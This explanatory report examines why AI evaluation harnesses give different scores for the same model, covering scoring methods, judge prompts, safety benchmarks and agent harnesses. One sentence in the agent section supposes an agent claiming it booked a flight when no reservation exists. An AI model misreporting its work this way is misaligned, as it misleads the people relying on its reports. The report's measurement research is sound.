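# Conformance testing for AI evaluation harnesses: can known-answer tests and certification make safety scores agree?

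## What is an evaluation harness, and what would it mean for two to agree?

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark on an AI model and turns the model's outputs into a score. The benchmark is mostly data: a set of questions or tasks, called items, and usually an answer key. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, describes the benchmark as the "what" of an evaluation and the harness as the "how". The harness fetches the items, words the prompts, calls the model, reads and marks the responses, and reports a number.

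More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. This is a problem for safety work because people tend to read a safety score as a pass or a fail, or as evidence that one model is safer than another, and changing the harness can reverse either conclusion. Standards bodies have only recently taken up the problem. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

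People who build AI agents often also use "harness" for the code that lets a model act, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) documents how much the definitions differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". "Scaffold" is the safer word for the code around an agent because it leaves "harness" for the evaluation software.

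Four harnesses, with their maintainers:

- lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, covers more than 60 benchmarks, by the count on LM Evaluation Harness' own site.
- HELM comes from Stanford CRFM, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* explains. Volunteers have looked after it since June 1, 2026, when, under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, it stopped gaining features and leaderboard results.
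- Inspect is the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which describes it in *Inspect* and ships it with over 200 ready-made evaluations.
- Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

### One item, from file to score

The following question comes from an invented benchmark on household safety. Which of these must never go into a bucket with bleach: (A) table salt, (B) ammonia-based glass cleaner, (C) olive oil or (D) cold water? The correct answer is B.

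The harness loads the item as a table row containing the question, the options and the position of the right one, then uses the row to fill in a template. In lm-evaluation-harness, a short configuration file holds the template and the scoring rules (LM Evaluation Harness, *Concepts & Architecture*). A typical prompt has a line of instructions, the question, the lettered options and the cue "Answer:". Worked examples, which are other questions with their answers filled in, may come first to show the model the pattern. For a model trained on conversation, the harness may also add chat format, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

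Reasonable people fill in the template differently. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, send multiple-choice items as plain text but use chat format for harmful requests, reasoning that an assistant refuses in its own turn. LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats* offers four built-in layouts for one question, two of which leave the answer options out of the prompt. Some differences are tiny. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the 57-subject exam MMLU. One had an extra space, and another added the word "Choices" and omitted the line that names the subject.

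Next the harness calls the model, with settings such as temperature (how randomly it chooses words) and a cap on the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raised the cap from 8 tokens to 1,024, one model's score on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 0.08% to 93.18%, because the lower cap had cut off every answer. According to IBM Research, model developers disclose settings like temperature less than a quarter of the time.

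If the model has written text, the harness must find the answer in it. This is called answer extraction, and it usually relies on a text pattern, such as "the letter after 'The answer is'". The harness compares the extracted answer with the key, gives one point or none, and averages over all items. The extraction rule also affects the score. Verma ran three extraction rules over one fixed set of outputs and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%.

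### Two ways to read an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a harness can get an answer from it in two ways. In log-probability scoring, the harness looks up how probable each listed option is as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one, without the model writing anything. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes freely and the harness extracts an answer from the text.

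An option of several tokens needs a sum. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, the log-probability is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Every term is zero or negative, so long options tend to lose. Many harnesses therefore divide by the number of tokens, a correction that *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) applies for this reason. Others avoid the problem by comparing only the letters A to D. Here is the bleach item with invented numbers:

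| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full text | Same, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Table salt (2 tokens) | 0.08 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| B. Ammonia-based glass cleaner (5 tokens) | 0.20 | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| C. Olive oil (2 tokens) | 0.02 | −6.2 | −3.1 |
| D. Cold water (2 tokens) | 0.01 | −4.6 | −2.3 |

Harnesses can do log-probability scoring in different ways, and the choice can change a model's score. Here, comparing the log-probabilities of the answer letters selects B, which earns a point. Comparing the log-probabilities of the full answer texts selects D, which earns nothing. Dividing each text's log-probability by its number of tokens selects B again.

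When the same model generates its answer as text, the result changes. The four letters have a combined probability of only 0.31, and the most likely next token is "The", at 0.45, so the model writes: "The danger here is chloramine gas. A glass cleaner with ammonia in it will release it." A rule that looks for "The answer is" followed by a letter finds no match and gives no point. A cruder rule that takes the first standalone capital letter picks the "A" that opens the second sentence, which is the option for table salt, and also gives no point. The model was right under letter-based log-probability scoring and is wrong under generated-answer scoring, though a human marker would have passed it both times. The opposite also happens, because a model that needs to reason before it answers can have poor letter probabilities right after "Answer:" and still reach B in its written answer.

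Both methods remain in use for practical reasons as much as principled ones. Companies that sell access to closed models often do not expose the probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses log-probabilities for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares the methods. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) objects that log-probabilities ignore what the model would actually write. It instead uses a separate model only to find the final choice in each written answer. That model is told not to solve the question, and it can report that there is no clear answer or that there are several conflicting ones. On the other hand, some small models cannot handle lettered options at all, and a test that requires a letter from them mostly measures that inability. Hugging Face raised the opposite concern, that restricting the model to the listed options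 may help weak models too much.

The choice of scoring method can decide a study's conclusion. Abbas and colleagues compressed a small model by storing its weights at lower precision, then measured how its accuracy changed on a test of telling true answers from hallucinated ones. Accuracy rose 9.8 points with per-token scoring of the option text and fell 13.6 points with lettered options.

### When a model grades, and when the model acts

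Many safety items have no answer key. They ask for help with something harmful, and the score depends on whether the model refuses, helps a little or helps fully. A harness can search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, or it can pass the reply to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a written rubric. Of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied, 61.4% support setting up a judge. A judge can handle varied wording that a text search would miss, but the score then also depends on the judge's version, instructions and randomness. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check judges against human grades on a representative sample.

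Every step is more complicated when the system being tested is an agent. An agent is a model working in a loop, where it calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, sees the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold supplies the tools, the instructions and the loop. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, so the score reflects both. Marking also changes, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A harness that grades the transcript will then give a different result from one that grades the database.

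Agents also run out of time or tokens, and evaluators have to decide how to score the unfinished runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60, fails 20 and hits the time limit on the other 20. It scores 60% if timeouts count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. This choice is part of the reporting rule, the procedure that turns recorded runs into a score. The rule also covers how to combine repeated attempts at the same task. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed on all three of three attempts about 42% of the time, and on at least one about 98% of the time. Evaluators report both quantities, under the easily confused names pass^k and pass@k respectively.

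### Four kinds of agreement

With this many moving parts, "the two harnesses agree" can mean several things.

Agreement can mean that two harnesses, given the same item and settings, send the model identical prompts, down to the last space. You can check this without running a model, by capturing the prompts and comparing them.

Agreement can mean that two harnesses give the same score to the same output. A tester can check this by feeding the chloramine answer to both and seeing whether each gives it zero. Again, this doesn't require running the model under test, although a harness that grades with a judge model still has to run the judge.

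Agreement can also mean that two harnesses report the same benchmark score, within a margin. Requiring exact equality would be too strict, because a model's outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero. The International Network names the way a provider batches requests as one cause. Evaluators therefore need to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, before they see the results. Two harnesses can also report the same score while disagreeing about individual items. If one marks items 1 to 80 of a hundred as correct and the other marks items 21 to 100, both report 80% but they disagree about 40 items.

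Finally, two harnesses can rank models in the same order. If one harness scores every model ten points lower than the other, the ranking stays the same. But when two models have similar scores, a two-point difference on only one of them can reverse their order.

Which kind of agreement matters depends on how the score will be used. Say a company will release a model only if it refuses at least 90% of harmful requests. If one harness puts the model at 92% and another at 88%, the release decision depends on which harness the company uses, even if both rank every model in the same order. A customer choosing the safer of two models needs only the ranking. As for prompts, the International Network holds that scoring should always be comparable, but that an evaluator who wants to know how much a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to the model. That seems right, so a difference in prompts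 is not in itself a defect.

### Agreement without validity

Two harnesses could agree in all four senses and still both mismeasure safety. Zhao and colleagues separate two engineering problems, whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to and whether the software carries out the measurement correctly.

Two harnesses that detect refusals with the same phrase list will agree on every reply, including the refusals they both miss. Abbas and colleagues compared a common type of detector, which looks for any of 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply, with human labels. It found 33.3% of the refusals. It missed some because one family of models typed curly apostrophes that the phrase list did not match, and others because the refusal began after a long preamble. The researchers had made the sample harder by deliberately including 20 replies with these two features, but even outside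 that group the detector found only 60% of the refusals. The human labels were also uncertain. Before they were reconciled, the two annotators' agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An error of this kind can reverse which of two models appears safer. Abbas and colleagues show algebraically, for compressed and uncompressed versions of a model, that a better-than-chance detector with the same error rates on both versions can shrink the difference between them but not reverse it, whereas a detector with different error rates can reverse it. The same algebra applies to two unrelated models. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and model B refuses 80%, and the detector, which never raises a false alarm, catches 60% of A's refusals and 95% of B's. The measured refusal rates are then 54% for A and 76% for B, so every harness that uses this detector will rank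 the less safe model higher.

### Specifications, vectors and references

In software engineering, a conformance test checks whether a program meets its specification, which sets out what the program must do. The simplest conformance tests use test vectors, each of which pairs a fixed input with the output that a correct implementation must give. Cryptographers check encryption software this way. The chloramine answer could serve as a test vector for a harness. The input would be the recorded text plus the rule "take the letter after 'The answer is'", and the required output would be "no answer found, score zero", so a harness that returns A fails.

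A reference implementation is a version of a program whose behaviour people take as correct. For MMLU, the code published by its creators at Berkeley became the reference implementation more or less by default. Hugging Face reports that after the dispute over leaderboard scores, EleutherAI's community reworked the MMLU code in lm-evaluation-harness to match the original's numbers. A reference implementation gives an answer for every case, including cases its programmers never thought about, so behaviour they didn't intend becomes part of the standard. A written specification, by contrast, leaves open every step that nobody thought to write down.

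## How far apart are scores on question-answering and safety benchmarks?

The dispute over MMLU began in 2023, when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at Berkeley published. Hugging Face ran eight models through both code bases and through HELM. These are the accuracies for five of them, in percent:

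| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

HELM and the Berkeley code agreed to within 2.5 points on all eight models, but lm-evaluation-harness scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower. The three differed mainly in how they scored answers. The Berkeley code used log-probability scoring on the four letters, lm-evaluation-harness used it on whole answers (letter and text together), and HELM used generated-answer scoring. The prompts also differed slightly, and Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so these numbers can't show exactly how much each contributed. But HELM's prompt also differed from Berkeley's, with little effect on the scores,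 so the scoring of whole answers is the likelier cause.

No fixed correction would have repaired the leaderboard, because lm-evaluation-harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. GPT-NeoX-20B, which had scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, gained seven points. Falcon-40B rose to first place from third under the other two code bases.

After EleutherAI's community brought its MMLU code into line with Berkeley's, Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. A user then pointed out, in a forum thread called *Score gap in arc challenge*, that two 30-billion-parameter models were listed at 59.2 and 60.1 on ARC, a set of school science questions, when they should have scored about 66. A maintainer replied that LLaMA-based models treat white space differently and that the old harness had put them at a disadvantage, so all of them needed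 another run. The leaderboard's second version dropped the old benchmarks because, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models had reached human-level scores on several of them, including MMLU, and some newer models showed signs of contamination.

A later and larger comparison on MMLU found much smaller gaps. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang reran 25 models and compared the results with the scores the developers had reported. Eighteen of the 25 were within two points, and the largest gap was 5.0 points. The larger gaps were mostly for closed models, all eight of which scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported. Of the 17 open models, 16 were within two points in either direction.

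Mai and Liang give several reasons why a developer's score may be hard to reproduce. Some developers tested private snapshots of their models, and many did not publish enough of their prompts for others to rebuild them. When Google compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, it used an elaborate reasoning procedure only for its own model, which raised Gemini Ultra's score from 83.7% to 90.04%. HELM's procedure was not fully uniform either, because Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences and Mai and Liang added an instruction for it to answer with a single letter. Gaps of this size can reverse close comparisons. Claude 2.1 led Qwen1.5-72B by one point in the developers' figures but trailed it by almost four in HELM's.

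### The three-institute pilot of 2024

The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tried to coordinate their tests, unlike the developers and volunteers, whose lack of coordination could explain the differences above. In October and November 2024, the institutes used two harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot, to test one open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Their technical staff met weekly. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results.

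On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the US got 96.4% and Singapore 89.9%. The UK got 94.8%. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to output parsing (their term for answer extraction) and to the limit on the number of reasoning tokens. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the harness had caused more than half of the wrong answers in Singapore's first run.

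The institutes treated SQuAD 2.0 differently. This benchmark asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer, so it also tests whether a model makes things up. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see what would happen. Scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before the answer | Instructions | F1 (%) |
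|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | yes | prescriptive | 82.7 |

The 9.4-point spread is larger than the one on GSM8K, but no bug caused it. The US team had spent extra time tuning its prompt for this benchmark, which raised its score. Because that team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the pilot cannot separate their effects. The institutes responded by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies instead of settling on one.

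The pilot is better evidence than its size suggests. The model was large and capable, so weak instruction-following is a poor explanation for the GSM8K gap. The participants were also specialists who had planned the exercise together, yet they had to read each other's transcripts to discover that one of them was undercounting by six points.

### One model in three packages

The pilot's benchmarks mostly measured ability. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied benchmarks that people cite as evidence about alignment, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. In one part of the study, they ran a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect with nominally identical settings: 16-bit weights, no random sampling, no worked examples, 300 items and the same random seed.

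| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.460 | 0.617 | 0.677 | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not available | 0.910 | 0.683 | 22.7 points |

The three packages scored different things, although their settings alone would suggest nearly equal numbers. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compared the log-probabilities of the full answer texts, while Inspect showed the model lettered options and compared the letters. Li and colleagues describe HELM as ranking the joined question and options by likelihood. That description may be wrong, because Mai and Liang describe the HELM method of the same name as having the model write the letter itself.

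The packages may also have used different questions, because each drew its 300 items through its own data loader and the same seed does not guarantee the same draw. Different questions probably explain only a small part of the range. If each package had drawn its items independently and at random, chance would produce a gap of more than about eight points less than 5% of the time, and the observed gaps are over 20 points.

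Li and colleagues call the comparison a case study. They do not measure how much of the gap comes from the prompt, chat format or scoring, because that would require rewriting the task definitions in all three packages. They also did not use the latest software; their version of Inspect dates from August 2024. But the result shows that a user could publish every setting on that list and a reader could still be unable to reproduce the score to within 20 points.

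### How often a ranking flips

The larger part of *SafetyRepro* stays inside one harness, which Li and colleagues wrote themselves, and asks how often ordinary choices change which of two models comes out ahead. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks and varied four things:

- the prompt: a bare question, a question with a role for the model to play, detailed instructions, or a request to reason step by step
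- the number of worked examples: none, three or five
- the sampling: always the likeliest token, or random sampling at temperature 0.3 or 0.7, averaged over five runs
- the scoring: generated-answer or log-probability

Generated-answer scoring allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it adds 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48 configurations per model on each of four benchmarks. The fifth benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, supports only log-probability scoring and has 12 configurations per model. Three models therefore produce 612 scores.

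For two models A and B on one benchmark, let $N_A$ be the number of configurations in which A scores strictly higher, $N_B$ the number in which B does, and $N$ the total, ties included. The rank-flip rate is

$$\rho_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}.$$

The rate is the share of configurations that reverse the more common verdict. If A wins six of ten configurations, B wins three and one is a tie, the rate is 3/10, or 0.3. A rate of zero means that no configuration reverses the winner, though some may produce a tie. The maximum is 0.5, when A and B each win half the configurations.

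For each benchmark, the table shows the flip rate for the pair of models that flipped most. It also shows how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared in at least one configuration.

| Benchmark | Subject | Highest rank-flip rate | Orderings that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | popular misconceptions | 23/48 = 0.479 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | social bias | 21/48 = 0.438 | 4 of 6 |
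| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 17/48 = 0.354 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | needless refusal of safe requests | 14/48 = 0.292 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 3/12 = 0.250 | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could choose which model comes first and which comes last by choosing the configuration. Five of the six orderings are possible without sampling at temperature 0.7, but the sixth depends on it, and Li and colleagues concede that this is not a standard setting for these benchmarks.

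Using the same scoring method throughout makes model rankings more consistent on some benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, all 12 log-probability configurations put the three models in the same order, while the 36 generated-answer configurations produced four different orders. On XSTest, the generated-answer configurations produced all six possible orders.

Whether a model passes a benchmark can also depend on the configuration. Mistral-7B passes a 50% threshold on TruthfulQA in 24 of 48 configurations. Qwen's scores on that benchmark range from 14.0% to 69.3%.

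It is unclear how far this carries beyond the experiment, because the models are small, between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues compressed their weights to 4 bits so that they would run on consumer hardware. The compression seems to have had a limited effect. When the researchers repeated a narrow set of configurations at 16 bits, the models kept the same order in 17 of 18 cases, and scores moved by a median of 1.7 points, although one moved by 20.7.

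Model size is the more serious concern. Li and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 34-billion-parameter Yi, using four configurations. The spread between the highest and lowest XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA the spread grew in both families, reaching 63.1 points for the larger Qwen. The XSTest result may well overstate the spread for bigger models, and there is no sign that the TruthfulQA spread shrinks with size, though two larger models are weak evidence for either conclusion.

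The rank-flip rate also counts a reversal however small the lead. With about 295 items per benchmark, a single question can decide which model scores higher in a configuration, and a reversal that small could be due to chance. Readers need the score differences to judge whether the reversals matter.

*SafetyRepro* also reports a code review that found eight faults in an earlier version of the researchers' own harness. The worst fault cut long prompts at the wrong end, so in some runs with worked examples the model never received the question. The harness did not crash and kept reporting plausible scores. When Li and colleagues fixed the faults and repeated all 612 evaluations, one score changed by 51 points.

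### Rerunning HELM's published records

A silent fault like this is hard to see in an average score. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built a shared file format for evaluation results that can hold each item's prompt, output and score. To test the format, they reran three older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item with those HELM had released. They matched items by prompt and reference-answer text, and counted two scores as agreeing only if numerically equal.

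Three of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark could not be compared, all of them on Entity-Matching, a task of deciding whether two product listings describe the same thing. HELM's records and the rerun each held 1,000 examples, numbered in the same way, but had none in common. Batzner and colleagues traced this to pandas, a common library for handling tables. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and samples from it with a fixed seed, but different versions of pandas order the rows differently, so the same seed picks different rows. A researcher who matched the examples by number would have seen a complete overlap but compared answers to unrelated questions.

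Among the combinations that did match, the largest disagreement was for Pythia on a synthetic reasoning task. In HELM's records every output was empty and scored zero, while the rerun had real answers and low but non-zero scores. Pythia had produced text both times, but HELM's recipe ended replies at the first line break. In the official run every reply began with a line break, so the harness trimmed it to nothing. The official run used a commercial hosting service, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on local machines. The published zero therefore resulted from how the stopping rule interacted with the host, and had little to do with reasoning.

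WikiFact, which tests factual recall, was less troubling. Scores agreed on about 92% of items for all three models, and some disagreement is inevitable because the recipe calls for random sampling at temperature 1. If a model has probability $p$ of getting an item right, two independent runs give it the same score with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is about 0.92 when $p$ is 0.04. This calculation only approximates the actual comparison, because HELM's records contain one output per item and the rerun's contain five.

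Batzner and colleagues could not explain some smaller remaining disagreements, mostly for Pythia. The evidence is consistent with different numerical precision, a different tokenizer or a different copy of the weights. These are old models on old software, so the rate of agreement is weak evidence about HELM today. The causes of disagreement will stay relevant for longer, because the libraries and hosts that every harness depends on keep changing.

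*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) provides a newer comparison with HELM's results. Its researchers adapted 14 HELM benchmarks for their own software and compared the rankings of the three models that both had tested. The models ranked in a different order on four of the benchmarks. The outputs showed that models were failing to give answers in the required format, so the scores reflected those failures instead of ability. The average rank correlation with HELM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.25 on those four benchmarks and 0.74 on the other ten. This gap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers selected the four for their disagreement with HELM, and with only three models, a swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Still, an independent reimplementation kept HELM's ordering on most of the benchmarks.

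### Different graders for harmful requests

Li and colleagues did not test judge models or benchmarks of harmful requests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that the common graders for such requests differ in what they count as a successful attack. Early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal, even if the reply was useless. Some trained classifiers check for harmful content, but a reply can be offensive without answering the request, and it can answer a dangerous request in neutral language. Judge models are meant to assess whether the reply fulfils the request, but some grade the reply as a whole and others break the request into weighted sub-questions.

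The instructions given to a judge model greatly affect its scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one reply from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same replies under 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to go claim by claim, whether they gave it an expert persona, and how they were worded.

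DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of that difference came from the wording of the judge's prompt. One claim-by-claim prompt introduced the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" and another as "a seasoned content safety specialist", with the rest of the text rephrased to match. DeepSeek V3 scored 13.3% with the first prompt and 33.3% with the second. GPT-4.1's rate never varied by more than 2.1 points.

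The ranking of the models varied much less. On average, fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models changed order between any two judge prompts (Kendall's τ of 0.89). DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every prompt, but the models in the middle traded places. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

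In Zhang's breakdown by category, the swings were smaller for the gravest risks. The harmful rate for requests to reproduce copyrighted material, a quarter of the benchmark, swung by 39.6 points, presumably because it is debatable whether a loose paraphrase does any harm. The rate swung by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and by 3.5 for cybercrime. This may somewhat reassure a developer who cares mainly about weapons, although 4.3 points is a lot when the average harmful rate in that category is only 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so the study cannot establish which of the 12 prompts was right.

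*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of defences against attacks on models, fits the same pattern, in which absolute scores vary but comparisons stay fairly stable. It graded replies with a small judge and then with a stricter one. The stricter judge lowered the attackers' success rate by 6.8 points on average, and by as much as 22, but never changed the direction of the study's main comparison. In one group of attacks, four judges given identical stored replies disagreed about whether code that had the structure of an attack but lacked the harmful part counted as a success.

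*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) graded replies from 79 models with both a keyword search and a judge model. The keyword search counted more attacks as successful, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, so unequal grader errors, which can reverse a ranking, mostly did not do so here. However, because the 79 models range widely in safety, the correlation can stay high even if many models with similar scores swap places, and buyers and regulators tend to compare models with similar scores.

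### How typical are the large gaps?

Nearly all of these cases come from people who were looking for discrepancies or had already noticed one, so they cannot show how common large gaps are. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) come closest to a base rate in *Evaluation Cards*. They gathered about 100,000 public results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so there is usually no second score to compare.

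Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in only 7.2% of the pairings with more than one reporter. But when Reuel and colleagues looked only at the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric, the difference exceeded the threshold in 94. The threshold is the same however many items a benchmark has, so some of those differences will be due to chance. The causes of the rest would be difficult to trace, because 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun them, such as the temperature or the token limit.

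The best reassuring evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers. It compared how four software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that no two did it the same way. lm-evaluation-harness ends its prompt with an instruction to think step by step and samples at temperature 0 by default. One OpenAI library requires a last line in a fixed format and uses temperature 0.5, while another requests only the letter and uses 1.0. A library from the chip company Groq uses the same fixed format but omits the request to reason.

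Even so, Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. It also tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 of the benchmark's 198 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

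This does not prove that the settings are equivalent, because that much noise could easily hide a real effect of two or three points, which would matter to anyone with a strict pass mark. But it is strong evidence against the idea that any change of prompt can move any score by 20 points. Epoch AI thinks prompts make little difference to modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, though they used to matter more. That fits the other evidence reasonably well, since the widest prompt and scoring effects above come from small models or models from 2023. Lower sensitivity to prompts would not have protected the three institutes from a faulty token limit, and it does not help with graders, where Zhang's large swings involve recent models.

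Epoch AI found one source of variation that persisted on GPQA-Diamond, the company hosting the model. It ran several open models through different hosts with everything else held constant, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. For gpt-oss, one host never correctly received the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all earned the same score. Part of the spread arose because Epoch AI counted failed calls as wrong answers in this experiment. In its regular benchmarking, it almost always resolves such errors before reporting a score.

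## How far apart are scores when the model acts as an agent?

In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, switched from Vivaria, the harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It then compared the results of five models that had attempted the same tasks in both harnesses. This comparison isolates the effect of changing an agent's harness more cleanly than any other.

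METR reports a time horizon instead of a percentage. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. These are the horizons in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
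| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, though some figures are higher in Inspect and others lower. Every Inspect figure falls within the confidence interval for the Vivaria one, but this is weak evidence that the two agree. As METR points out, the intervals allow for a different draw of tasks, and here the tasks were the same. The Vivaria interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is also so wide, from 104 to 1,285 minutes, that almost any result would have fallen inside it.

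A paired test is more sensitive because it compares the harnesses task by task, which cancels out differences in difficulty. METR ran one for each model and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR suspects the cause is the scaffold, including the prompts, which changed along with the harness, but it doesn't know why Vivaria's version suited those two models better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference, even though its horizon moved by 42 minutes. This is probably because the suite had few long tasks (14 of the 170 take a person eight hours or more), so a handful of results can shift a strong model's horizon a lot.

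METR also enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and ran three models on the new version in both harnesses. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119, so the earlier 16-minute drop for o3 did not recur. Updating the tasks made more difference than changing the harness. Between the old setup and the new one, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mostly to the tasks and random noise.

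So a harness effect can be too small to distinguish from noise, even on tasks that take hours. But METR's was a favourable case, because one organisation ran both systems, had written one of them and knew the tasks well. Two groups working separately from a benchmark's description would have much less in common.

### Changing the scaffold, or just running it again

To interpret a score difference between two scaffolds, you need to know how much scores vary when the setup stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs using three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix with a code patch. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two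 independent scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 2.1$ points, so a gap of up to about four points (two standard deviations) is unremarkable.

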